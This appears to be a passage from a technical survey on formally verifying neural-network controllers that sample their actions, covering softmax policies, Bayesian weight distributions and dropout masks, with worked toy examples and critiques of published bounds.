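Each run had a three-hour limit on a desktop computer with four processor cores. According to Bacci, the pendulum analysis ran out of time at seven steps with rectangles and at six with octagons. In these experiments, most of the running time went into building the model and little into solving it.

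In these tasks, the splitting mattered more than the exponential growth in the number of action sequences. Two actions over seven steps make only 128 sequences, but the largest cruise-control model had 24,184 abstract states. Without merging, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 nearly tripled the number of rectangles the verifier generated, from 3,981 to 11,334.

The uncertainty about probabilities can grow too. If an action's probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of taking it twice in a row lies between 0.25 and 0.81, so the width of the range grows from 0.4 to 0.56. Bacci writes that the threshold makes the probability range of a path shrink at every step, but this is not true in general.

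For deterministic controllers, a verifier can sometimes prove safety for any number of steps. It does this by finding an invariant, which it has once every new region falls inside regions it has already visited. Bacci considers this highly unlikely for sampled policies, because every action has a nonzero probability in every state and a few bad actions in a row usually lead out of any safe region.

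### Exact answers for discrete models

Gross and Spieker need no intervals, because they handle only systems with finitely many states. Their program starts at the initial state and asks the network for its action probabilities there. It adds every state that any action with positive probability can lead to, then repeats the process for each new state. The transition probabilities are

P(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

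where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the system from s to s′. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain cell with probability 0.2, this contributes 0.06. The result is a Markov chain with no choices left in it, and the model checker Storm computes the failure probability on the whole chain, apart from a small numerical error.

The method uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be any size. One of the policies had two layers of 1,024 neurons each, far more than Bacci and Parker's programs could probably handle. The method also allows random physics and an unlimited horizon. But it requires discrete states and actions, a memoryless policy, and a chain small enough to fit in the computer's memory.

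Rounding a continuous system to a grid would make it fit this method, but the result would apply to the grid rather than the original system. The computation would also be slow. In Bacci's thesis, listing every state to three decimal places took more than five hours for horizons longer than six steps.

Gross and Spieker tested PPO policies on three small games: Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road; Crazy Climber, where a climber dodges falling objects; and Avoidance, where an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. They compared the sampled policy with two simpler substitutes. The first was the same network restricted to its most likely action. The second was the game with no policy, where any action is allowed and Storm computes the highest achievable probability.

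| Event | Most likely action | Sampled policy | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Freeway: turns back to the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The chain for Crazy Climber had 40,960 states and took 1,313 seconds, almost all spent building the chain. The chain for Avoidance had 15,625 states and took 1,325 seconds. In all four cases, the sampled policy reached exactly as many states as the game with no policy. Building only the reachable part saves a lot of work when the controller is deterministic, but softmax gives every action some probability, so hardly any states can be left out.

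### Substitutes for the sampled policy

In Crazy Climber, always taking the network's most likely action never leads to a collision, but sampling actions from the same network leads to one with probability 1.0. Checking only the most likely action can therefore be badly misleading. The 1.0 is less alarming than it looks because the query has no time limit. If a collision remains possible from every state the climber can reach, even a tiny chance per step makes an eventual collision certain, so the result would be 1.0 whether a controller lasts ten steps or a million. For softmax policies, a bound over a fixed number of steps is usually more useful.

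In Avoidance the two figures agree, apparently because an agent that stands still happens to be in as much danger as one that moves around. The sampled policy reached 15,625 states, or 25³, which fits three objects moving on a grid of 25 cells. The deterministic version reached only 625, or 25², so its agent probably never left its cell.

In the walkway example, falling is never the most likely outcome, so the deterministic controller has a failure probability of 0 over two steps. The interval bound is 0.28 when starting from the edge. If any action is allowed, the worst-case failure probability is 1.

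Analyzing a policy as if it always took its most likely action gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on its failure probability when it samples. The analysis misses rare bad actions, as in Crazy Climber, but it can also overestimate the risk. For example, a policy that makes a single decision and chooses a fatal action with probability 0.51 fails 51% of the time when it samples, but 100% of the time if it always takes the most likely action.

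Allowing every action gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, because the sampled policy is one of the policies this allows. But that bound does not depend on anything the network has learned. A sound lower bound on the probability of success would need the worst choice of actions. The 1.0 for reaching the other side in Freeway is the best any policy could do, so it guarantees nothing about the trained one.

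Sets of actions are much more useful for deterministic networks. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) analyses networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The advice is deterministic, although the aircraft's response to it is random. For each cell of the state space, a verifier lists every piece of advice the network might give somewhere in the cell, and the calculation assumes the worst one. Most cells have only one entry, so the bound still depends on what the network learned, whereas with a softmax policy every cell's list would contain every action.

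Katz and colleagues also divide a cell when the failure probabilities of its possible successors differ widely. This rule depends on outcomes as well as actions, so it might well have split the large rectangles that led to the bound of 0.63.

For a controller that samples its actions when deployed, Gross and Spieker's Markov chain gives the failure probability itself if the system is discrete, and Bacci and Parker's IMDP gives a sound upper bound on it if the system is continuous.

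### Coverage in the 2026 survey and later work

The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues has no category for sampled actions and cites neither Bacci and Parker nor Gross and Spieker. The probabilistic methods it covers deal with uncertain inputs, random environments or sampling by the verifier. Its list of open challenges includes policies with memory, teams of agents and rare failures over long horizons, but not policies that sample their actions.

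One of the survey's examples shows why the omission matters. A robot with an obstacle straight ahead must never choose "forward", and the survey encodes this as a requirement that "left" or "right" always has a higher output than "forward". This requirement is correct for a robot that takes the highest-scoring action. But if the outputs are 0 for "forward" and 2 for each turn, the network meets the requirement, while a softmax policy with those logits still chooses "forward" with probability 0.06.

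Much of the recent work with COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, also assumes one action per state. Examples are *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance; *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025); and *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), which examines policies written by language models.

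As of December 2026, the only later method for sampled actions appears to be in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025). It verifies policies that are small quantum circuits, whose outputs are random because quantum measurement is random. Gross simulates each circuit on an ordinary computer to get its exact action probabilities, then builds the same kind of Markov chain as before. Hardware noise changes these probabilities, so the method can include any noise model that doesn't vary with time.

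The largest of these chains had 496 states. On Freeway, the quantum policy reached the other side with probability 0.62 and took 84 seconds to analyze, compared with 0.70 and 4 seconds for an ordinary network. In a small skiing game, adding a little noise of one type raised the quantum policy's success rate to 27% above the ordinary network's. Gross did not try to train strong policies, so the comparison is weak evidence about quantum control in general.

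Nobody seems to have extended Bacci and Parker's method for continuous states, but implementing it would now take less programming. Bacci and Parker had to extend a model checker to solve their IMDPs, whereas Storm now supports IMDPs directly, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) show in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. The method would not run much faster, because solving the IMDPs was never the slow part.

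The tighter models in *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), which also limit the total probability of reaching a group of regions, could help more. Suppose a verifier could show that the robot at the edge of the walkway has a combined probability of at most 0.5 of ending up at the edge or in the drop. The worst distribution would then be 0.2 for the drop, 0.3 for the edge and 0.5 for the middle, and the two-step bound would fall from 0.28 to 0.26. Both this paper and *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) address noise in the controlled system. To apply either to a sampled policy, a verifier would still have to compute the action probabilities from the network, region by region.

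## Reach-avoid bounds over a distribution of weights

A softmax policy chooses from a short list of actions, so a verifier can bound the probability of each one. This doesn't work for a BNN controller, because its weights can take infinitely many values and almost every draw gives a slightly different action. The verifier can instead prove that every network in a region of weight space satisfies the reach-avoid property, calculate the probability of drawing weights from that region, and add up these probabilities over many regions.

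Lechner and colleagues prove one such region safe and stop the controller from drawing outside it. The method in this section keeps the controller's full distribution and counts every draw that the verifier has not proved good as a failure.

### Adding up boxes of weights

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* introduced the calculation for a single pass through a network. Let X be a region of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The aim is to bound

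P_safe = Pr[ π_w(x) ∈ Y for every x in X ]

where the chance comes from the draw of w.

The algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior and widens it into a box by a set margin. Bound propagation then encloses every output that the inputs in X and the weights in the box can produce. If all of these outputs are acceptable, the algorithm keeps the box. After many draws it makes the boxes disjoint and adds up their probabilities. For independent Gaussian weights with means μ_j and standard deviations σ_j, and with box i running from l_ij to u_ij in weight j, this gives

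P_safe ≥ Σ_i Π_j ½·[ erf((u_ij − μ_j)/(σ_j·√2)) − erf((l_ij − μ_j)/(σ_j·√2)) ]

The error function, erf, measures areas under the bell curve, so each factor is the probability that one weight falls between its two limits. The random draws only affect which ranges of weights the algorithm checks, so unlucky draws lower the bound but cannot make it wrong.

A network with two weights, which Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use as an illustration, is small enough to work through by hand. Both weights follow a standard normal distribution. For an input of 1 the output is max(w_2·max(w_1, 0), 0), and outputs up to 1 are acceptable. The output exceeds 1 only if both weights are positive and their product is above 1. Five boxes cover most of the safe weights:

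| w_1 | w_2 | Largest output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.466 |
| −3 to −1 | −3 to 3 | 0 | 0.157 |
| −1 to 1 | −3 to −1 | 0 | 0.107 |
| 1 to 3 | −3 to 0 | 0 | 0.078 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 0.054 |

The total is 0.862, and the exact probability is 0.948. The difference comes from safe weights that no box covers, such as w_1 = 0.5 with w_2 = 1.5. Adding two thin boxes, with one weight between 0 and 1/3 and the other between 1 and 3, would raise the bound to 0.904. The safe region has a curved edge, so a finite number of boxes cannot fill it completely.

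If boxes overlap, adding their probabilities counts some draws more than once. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, correct for this with the Bonferroni inequality, which subtracts the probability of each pairwise overlap. They also give an upper bound. If every network in a box gives an unacceptable output for at least one input in X, the box is unsafe, and P_safe is at most 1 minus the total probability of unsafe boxes. In the example, the output is above 1 whenever both weights lie between 1 and 3, except when both equal 1. That box has probability 0.025, so P_safe lies between 0.862 and 0.975.

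With both a lower and an upper bound, a verifier can tell whether the controller is bad or the proof is just loose. Wicker and colleagues computed both for 40 small BNNs that advise pilots which way to turn when another aircraft approaches. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions. The probability of correct advice throughout a region was certainly above 0.98 in about 74% of them and certainly below 0.05 in about 21%. About 6% remained undecided. The computation took 61 hours. A low probability means that most draws of the weights give wrong advice for at least one encounter in the region. Whether the aircraft would then collide depends on the rest of the flight.

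### Why large networks are hard

On another aircraft benchmark, with a BNN of 512 hidden neurons, *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports lower bounds between 0.97 and 0.9999 for four properties. Interval bounds took at most 136 seconds. Linear bounds took about five times as long and raised the lower bounds by less than 0.02.

The same paper reports good results on images of handwritten digits, including bounds within 5% of a sampled estimate for a network with two layers of 512 neurons. Those results now look doubtful because Batten and colleagues found an error in the published code that affected the computed probability. After they corrected it, the method certified an average probability of only 22% for a network of that size. They reran the method only on image classifiers, so it is unknown whether the error also affected the closed-loop results below.

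The networks in that test were also close to deterministic, with standard deviations of about 0.00001 for their weights. Wider posteriors are harder to verify because a box small enough to prove safe holds very little of the probability, as in the earlier calculations for a single box. Batten and colleagues point out that drawing more boxes of the same size does not solve this, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

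Their algorithm instead starts with a small box around each draw and widens it until bound propagation can no longer prove it safe. A refined version uses the network's gradient to widen the box further in directions that do not make it less safe. For example, a weight that feeds an inactive neuron can change without affecting the output, as long as the neuron stays inactive.

When each method used the same number of bound-propagation calls, the average certified probability for a network with one layer of 128 neurons was 26.0% with fixed boxes, 56.9% with growing boxes and 58.4% with the gradient. None of the three methods certified anything for a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons.

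Batten and colleagues prove that, for the same draws, plain growth cannot do worse than fixed boxes. They state the same for the gradient version, but their proof fails there because the first box is larger than the fixed box and may be rejected where the fixed box would pass. A small enough starting size should avoid this in practice, and the gradient version did at least as well as fixed boxes on every network they tested.

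Another way to avoid the problem is to estimate the one-pass probability from randomly drawn networks, as in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019).

### From one pass to a whole run

Multiplying one-pass bounds over the steps of a run gives a very weak guarantee, because it counts every bad draw as a failure. A closed-loop bound should instead account for the state the system reaches after a bad draw.

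*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) bounds the reach-avoid probability by using weight boxes inside its backward recursion. Wicker and colleagues extended the method in 2023. In both papers, the Bayesian neural network is a learned model of the physics, f^w(x, u), and the controller is deterministic.

Let K_k(q) be the lower bound on the probability of success that the verifier stores for cell q at step k. It is 1 for goal cells and, at the deadline, 0 for all others. Working backwards, the verifier goes through these steps for each remaining safe cell:

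1. Choose a threshold c. Wicker and colleagues take the highest value of K_{k+1} among nearby cells.
2. Draw weights from the posterior and widen them into a box.
3. Enclose the controller's actions over the whole cell, and from these enclose every next state that the weights in the box allow.
4. Keep the box if every cell that this enclosure touches has a K_{k+1} of at least c.
5. After enough draws, set K_k(q) to c times the total probability of the kept boxes, reduced by a factor for environmental noise.

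The lower bound is sound for any threshold c. If the sampled weights fall in a kept box, the system moves to a cell from which it succeeds with probability at least c, and all other samples contribute at least zero. Raising c increases the contribution of each kept box, but fewer boxes meet the threshold.

The verifier can also use several thresholds to sort the weights into bands by the value of the cell they lead to. It then multiplies the probability of each band by the lowest value in that band. For policies built to maximise the bound, the formula in both papers uses the highest value in each band, which would not give a lower bound. The printed algorithm for computing bounds uses the lowest value, which is correct.

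### Moving the BNN into the controller

To adapt the recursion to a BNN controller, replace f^w(x, u) with f(x, π_w(x)). The physics f is now fixed and the chance comes from the controller's weights. For a cell q and a threshold c, the good weights are

{ w : K_{k+1} ≥ c in the cell containing f(x, π_w(x)), for every x in q }

The proof needs no other change, because it assumes only that the next state depends on the present state and a fresh draw of w. In step 3, the verifier now passes the weight box through the controller to get a range of actions, then passes that range through the known physics.

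Wicker and colleagues prove their theorem only for a BNN model with a deterministic controller. They cite Lechner and colleagues for BNN controllers, but Lechner and colleagues do not compute a probability of success. Neither paper therefore contains the adapted recursion, although it is a short step from Wicker and colleagues' theorem.

The toy loop is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the goal is to bring the state within 0.25 of zero in at most two steps while keeping its absolute value below 1. States with absolute value between 0.25 and 0.5 form the middle cell, and those between 0.5 and 1 form the outer cell. As before, each step multiplies the state by 1.5 − w, but here a new w is drawn at each step.

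With one step left, every state in the middle cell reaches the goal if w lies between 1 and 2, which has probability 0.494. From the outer cell, w must lie between 1.25 and 1.75, which has probability 0.236. With two steps left, the draws from the middle cell fall into three bands:

| Weight drawn | Share of draws | Size of next state | Value with one step left | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
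| 1 to 2 | 0.494 | at most 0.25 | 1 | 0.4938 |
| 0.5 to 1, or 2 to 2.5 | 0.400 | at most 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.1977 |
| −0.5 to 0.5, or 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.106 | below 1 | 0.236 | 0.0249 |

The bound is the sum, 0.716. With a single threshold, the best bound would be 0.494, because a threshold of 1 leaves out the second and third rows. The true probability from 0.5, the worst state in the cell, is about 0.82. The remaining gap comes from the coarse cells. For instance, a state that has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.26 gets the same bound as one still at 0.5.

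A controller that keeps the first weight it samples reaches the goal from 0.5 within two steps with probability 0.696, so the lower bound of 0.716 does not hold for it.

### Certified bounds and simulated runs

The 2023 experiments use a puck that slides across a plane past obstacles to a goal. Its state has two positions and two velocities, and the controller applies a force in two directions. Wicker and colleagues modelled the system with a BNN that has one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and approximated its posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They first learned a policy in the usual way, by rewarding progress and penalising closeness to obstacles. They then built a second policy by working backwards through the recursion, trying 100 actions in each cell at each step and keeping the one with the highest bound.

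| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound | Share of states with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| Three obstacles | learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| Zigzag | learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| One obstacle | built for the bound | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| Three obstacles | built for the bound | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | built for the bound | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

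In the zigzag layout, the simulated runs apparently begin at the task's starting state, while the bound is averaged over the whole grid, including places from which success may be hard or impossible. The gap between 0.815 and 0.189 therefore does not measure how loose the bound is.

The learned policies have nearly equal average bounds in the three environments, but the bounds are distributed differently across states. Dividing each average by the share of states with a positive bound gives the average among those states alone, which is about 0.33 with one obstacle, 0.40 with three and 0.98 in the zigzag. In the zigzag, the method certified almost complete success from a fifth of the states and nothing from the rest. With one obstacle, it certified weak bounds over a much wider area.

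The comparison in the 2021 paper is fairer because Wicker and colleagues averaged the bound over the states where the simulated runs began. They calculated each simulated rate from 100 runs, all starting fairly close to the goal.

| System | Learned: simulated | Learned: certified | Built for the bound: simulated | Built for the bound: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacle | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
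| Car, zigzag | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacle | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

For learned policies, the bound was 0.21 to 0.33 below the success rate in simulation. Optimising the policy for the bound shrank the gap to about 0.03 for the puck and the hovercraft. It also made the puck succeed more often in simulation, so the bound rose both because the policy was better and because it was easier to verify. The original policy had not pushed the puck hard enough in one direction, and the new one corrected this.

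The gap between the bound and the simulated results is larger in some cases. In a layout with an obstacle between the puck and the goal, the bound was 0 for states directly behind the obstacle, although simulated runs reached the goal from there.

Depth makes the bounds looser because every layer adds error to bound propagation. In a separate test with 12 neurons per layer, on half of the one-obstacle layout, the average bound fell from 0.811 with one layer to 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. When Wicker and colleagues drew more weight samples for the three-layer model, its bound rose to 0.867 and the running time grew by half. Much of the drop therefore came from using too few samples. The one-layer bound might also have risen with more samples, but they don't report testing this.

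Certifying one layout over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and building a policy took eight. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The learned policy for one obstacle used a 35 × 35 × 5 × 5 grid, or 30,625 cells. If certification used the same grid, a puck that also moved up and down would need 175 times as many cells, and the six hours would become about six weeks.

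The papers also report single-step results for much larger systems, including a bound of about 0.5 for one with 48 state variables. In that step, the system has to move towards the goal or at least not away from it. These results show that the weight boxes can work with many inputs, but the grid still makes a full run impossible to certify at that size.

### A bound on the model or on the controller

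The certified bounds depend on the method used to approximate the posterior. For the learned policy in the one-obstacle layout, the average bound was 0.399 with variational inference (SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through) and 0.212 with HMC. Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to uncertainty, which was 5 to 10 times lower in the variational model than in the HMC model. When the sampled networks make more similar predictions, a larger share of them lead to the same good cells, so the bound rises.

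The comparison is imperfect because each policy was learned with its own model, and the one learned with variational inference also succeeded slightly more often in simulation (0.832 against 0.789 for HMC). For policies built to maximise the bound, the difference nearly vanished, with 0.762 for variational inference and 0.789 for HMC.

When the BNN models the physics, a narrower posterior can raise the bound while making it less trustworthy. Suppose an engineer controls a version of the toy loop with a fixed gain of 0.5 and does not know how fast the uncontrolled state grows. The controlled state shrinks if the growth factor is below 1.5. The true factor is 1.6, so the controlled state grows by 10% at every step and any run that starts away from zero eventually fails.

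A learned model that puts the growth factor at 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gives a probability of 0.977 that the state shrinks. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability would be 0.69. The overconfident model therefore gives the higher certified probability, even though the system always fails. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that the certified probability may not match the true one if the posterior is flawed. The theorem is still correct in that case because it applies to the model rather than the system.

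A BNN controller does not have this problem, because its software samples from its weight distribution. If an engineer halves the standard deviation of the gain in the original toy loop, the share of weights that keep the state from growing actually rises from 0.894 to 0.994.

### Posteriors stored as a list of networks

HMC represents the posterior by a list of sampled networks, and the puck experiments set the number of samples between 250 and 500. A box of positive width makes little sense for such a list, because the distribution has no probability between the sampled networks. In their 2023 work on one-pass robustness, Wicker and colleagues therefore shrink each box to a single point and give each network its own probability, which is 1/M if all M networks are equally likely.

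For a controller that picks one of the M networks at random at each step, and without environmental noise, the recursion for cells outside the goal but inside the safe set becomes

K_k(q) = (1/M) · Σ_m min K_{k+1}(q′)

where the minimum runs over all cells q′ that network m might reach from q. Cells outside the safe set count as 0. This needs no thresholds and no error functions. Each network has fixed weights, so any verifier for deterministic networks can find the reachable cells, and its bounds are tighter than they would be for a box of weights. No part of the distribution goes unexamined either. The running time grows in proportion to M.

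A list of M networks also makes it possible to guarantee safety without truncation. If a verifier finds one invariant that all M networks preserve, the controller stays safe forever, regardless of the order in which it draws them.

If a controller is deployed with its list of weights, the bound applies exactly to the software. For a learned model of the physics, the list contains 500 HMC samples from a continuous posterior, so the bound holds for those 500 laws of motion but is not guaranteed for the full posterior. The formula with error functions does not work for Gaussian posteriors with correlated weights. Wicker and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo integration for such cases, but this only estimates each box's probability, so the final bound is sound only if the verifier accounts for the sampling error.

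Lists are also faster to verify. In the aircraft study, computing the bounds took an average of 0.073 seconds for an HMC posterior and 0.544 seconds for a variational one, because single points never overlap and need no correction. The HMC networks also had higher certified bounds in that study, the reverse of the result for the learned puck policy, so a more spread-out posterior does not always mean a lower bound. The aircraft bounds were on the posterior's average prediction over a region of inputs, and Wicker and colleagues cite earlier evidence that HMC networks resist small input changes better.

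### Bounding the average output

Verifying a BNN controller that applies the exact average action of its posterior requires bounds on that average rather than on the probability of drawing good weights. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) computes such bounds without dividing the weight space into boxes.

Their method treats the layers of a network as the steps of a random process. It starts at the last layer and writes the average output as a function of the values entering that layer. It then averages this function over the weights of the layer before it, and continues back to the input. Reach-avoid probabilities are computed with the same kind of backward recursion, over time steps instead of layers. The recursion works here because the weights of different layers are independent, just as the draws at different time steps are when the controller redraws at every step. The exact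 functions soon become too complicated to compute, so the method bounds each one above and below with piecewise-linear functions.

BNN-DP handles Gaussian weights without cutting off their tails. An earlier method by Berrada and colleagues (2021), based on Lagrangian duality, requires weights with a limited range. On a benchmark of clothing images, Adams and colleagues report certified lower bounds averaging 93% better than that method's, in about a thousandth of the time. Wicker and colleagues, who considered the duality method for closed loops, say it gives tighter bounds than their own but requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

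Their closed-loop experiments use the fixed-margin weight boxes from 2020. Batten and colleagues tested growing boxes on image classifiers, and Adams and colleagues tested BNN-DP on regression and classification, so neither set of results comes from a feedback loop.

Growing boxes would fit into the recursion with little change, since the verifier can widen a box for as long as all its next states stay in good enough cells. This would require more bound-propagation calls for each of the many cells. BNN-DP might replace the boxes entirely. Each step of the recursion needs the average of K_{k+1} over the next state, and Adams and colleagues note that BNN-DP extends to other functions of the output that linear pieces can enclose. But K_{k+1} jumps at the border of every cell, so the linear pieces would have to stay below all the jumps, and on a coarse grid that could lose much of the accuracy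 gained.

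## Controllers that keep dropout switched on

A controller that keeps dropout on also draws from a finite list of networks, but the list is usually far too long to write out. Each dropout mask, or pattern of switched-off units, leaves one ordinary network, and all these networks share the same weights, as *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) describes. If the controller switches off each of n units independently with probability p, the drop rate, a mask with j units off has probability

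p^j · (1 − p)^{n−j}

Most software also multiplies the remaining units' outputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep the layer's average output unchanged, and a verifier has to include this scaling. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes how to add dropout to a network trained without it and tune the drop rate on validation data.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published method for verifying a trained dropout controller in a closed loop. The mask counts, multi-step bounds, mixed-integer encoding and grouping scheme below are unpublished derivations from elementary probability and standard verification techniques, and nobody seems to have tried them on a real controller.

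### The mask that switches everything off

A dropout controller samples from finitely many networks, so a verifier can check whether it is surely safe without the truncation that Gaussian weights need. But one of those networks has every unit off and outputs the same command in every state. With ten units and a drop rate of 0.1, this mask has a probability of one in ten billion, yet sure safety has to hold for every possible mask, however unlikely. If the controller redraws its mask at every step, this one could come up every time, so the system would have to stay safe under a constant command, which an upright pendulum cannot do.

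Suppose the toy loop's gain comes from ten hidden units, each adding 1/9 when it is on. At a drop rate of 0.1, an average of nine units are on, so the mean gain is still 1.0. With j units off, each step multiplies the state by (3.5 + j)/9, so the state shrinks if at most five units are off and grows if six or more are off. With all ten off, it grows by half. Two such steps in a row take it from 0.5 to 1.125, so the loop is not surely safe.

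The engineer can fix this by making the controller redraw any mask that turns off more than five units. The controller then rejects only about one mask in 6,800, and every mask it keeps shrinks the state, so the loop becomes surely safe.

### Checking masks one at a time

For a single step, the verifier takes a cell of states and a target set in which the next state should lie. Each dropout mask gives a deterministic network, which existing tools can analyse. For example, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) bounds the controller's output with any available network verifier and handles the physics separately. The verifier then adds up the probabilities of the masks for which it has proved that every state in the cell moves into the target set. This sum is a sound lower bound on the probability of reaching the target set from any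 state in the cell.

Starting with the most likely masks makes sense. The table is for ten units and a drop rate of 0.1, close to the rates of 0.08 to 0.1 that Michelmore and colleagues obtained by training. Each row assumes that all its masks pass.

| Most units off | Masks | One step, or one draw per run | 10 steps, new mask each step | 100 steps, new mask each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 0.930 | 0.483 | 0.0007 |
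| 3 | 176 | 0.987 | 0.879 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 386 | 0.9984 | 0.984 | 0.849 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.99985 | 0.9985 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shortcut depends on a low drop rate. At a rate of 0.5, all masks are equally likely, and the 386 masks with at most four units off account for only 38% of the probability. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues used that rate in the fully connected layers of a steering network in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018).

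### From one step to a whole run

If the controller keeps one dropout mask for the whole run, the verifier can check the network for each mask separately, and each network may have its own invariant. The bound is the total probability of the networks that pass, and it holds for runs of any length.

If the controller draws a new dropout mask at every step, proving each mask safe separately is not enough. Suppose one mask moves the state (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another moves it to (0, 2x). Either mask on its own brings every state to zero within two steps. But if the masks alternate, the state can go from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.2), (0.4, 0), (0, 0.8) and (1.6, 0). The verifier therefore needs a single invariant that all the listed masks preserve. If those masks have total probability P, the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least P^N, which gives the last two columns of the table.

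This bound can be very pessimistic. In the ten-unit toy loop, starting from 0.5, the bound in the row for five units is a 1.5% chance of failure over 100 steps. The true chance of ever failing is below 10⁻¹⁵, because |x|⁵³ is a supermartingale. A controller that keeps its first mask fails in about 1.5 runs out of 10,000.

The backward recursion for lists of networks is less conservative because it accounts for the states each mask leads to. For dropout, the sum weights each network by the probability of its mask instead of by 1/M. With ten dropout units, the verifier can include all 1,024 masks, which together account for all of the probability.

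### Sixty-four units

A layer of 64 units has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ masks. At a drop rate of 0.1, an average of 6.4 units are off, so the masks with only a few units off no longer hold most of the probability. The 679,121 masks with at most four units off hold 22% of the probability. Reaching 95% requires all the masks with up to ten units off, about 184 billion. At a thousand masks per second, checking them would take nearly six years for one cell of states.

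The expected number of dropped units matters most. Even with 64 units, a drop rate of 0.01 puts 97% of the probability on the 2,081 masks that drop at most two units.

The list of different networks is also shorter in small cells. A ReLU unit whose input is never positive in a cell outputs zero whether or not dropout switches it off. If only 12 of the 64 units in a single hidden layer are ever active there, the masks produce at most 4,096 different networks.

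### Letting a solver choose the mask

Mixed-integer programming avoids the list by making the mask one of the unknowns. Take a ReLU unit whose output h lies between 0 and H, and let d be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The next layer receives g = d·h, apart from the fixed scaling. This is a product of unknowns, but linear constraints express it exactly:

0 ≤ g ≤ H·d

h − H·(1 − d) ≤ g ≤ h

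With d = 0 the first line forces g to be 0, and with d = 1 the second forces g to equal h. Another constraint allows at most r units to be dropped. The solver searches for a state and a mask that produce an unsafe result. If none exist, every mask that drops at most r units is safe, and the bound is the binomial probability of dropping at most r units. For 64 units and r = 12, one search that finds no unsafe result would cover about four trillion masks and 99% of the probability.

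That search could still take exponential time, because each unit needs a yes-or-no variable for dropout as well as the one for its ReLU. The solver also determines only whether a bad mask exists, not how many there are. One bad mask with three units off would limit the simple bound to r = 2, even if every other mask were safe. The verifier can add a constraint that excludes this mask, subtract its probability and search again, which works well when bad masks are rare.

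### Bounding groups of masks

Bound propagation can cover a group of many masks at once by leaving some units undecided. An undecided unit outputs either 0 or its normal value, so the verifier gives it an interval that contains both. If verification fails for a group, the verifier splits it into masks with one of the undecided units on and masks with that unit off. The groups never overlap, and a group's probability is the product of the probabilities of its decided units' states.

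In the toy loop, the state doesn't grow if at least five units are on, whichever five they are. The verifier can therefore set units on or off in order and stop once five are on, which verifies a whole group of masks at once. The first group, with the first five units on, covers 32 masks and 59% of the probability. All 638 safe masks fit into 252 such groups. The reduction could be larger in networks where a few units have most of the influence, but wide intervals for the undecided units loosen the bounds.

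This is close to the weight boxes used for Gaussian posteriors. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that its method extends to dropout, but that the probability would then have to be estimated by Monte Carlo sampling. Groups of independently drawn masks don't need sampling because the product gives their probability exactly.

### Replacing the output distribution

Another approach replaces the network's output distribution with a simpler one and proves a bound on the distance between the two. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024) do this one layer at a time in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*. They approximate the distribution of a layer's values by a finite set of weighted points, pass these points through the activation function and the next random layer, and merge similar results to limit their number. If the network's weights are Gaussian,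 this produces a mixture of Gaussians.

The 2-Wasserstein distance measures the error. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound multiplies the error from each approximation by how much the later layers can amplify it, then adds up the results.

Dropout is hard for this method because the number of masks grows exponentially with a layer's width and the outputs form many separate clusters. For a digit classifier with one layer of 64 dropout units, Adams and colleagues proved an error bound of 94% of the output's typical size when they kept 10 mixture components, and 36% when they kept 10,000. With two such layers, the bound was still 90% with 10,000 components. For a network with one layer of 128 units and Gaussian weights, the bound was only 5% with a small mixture.

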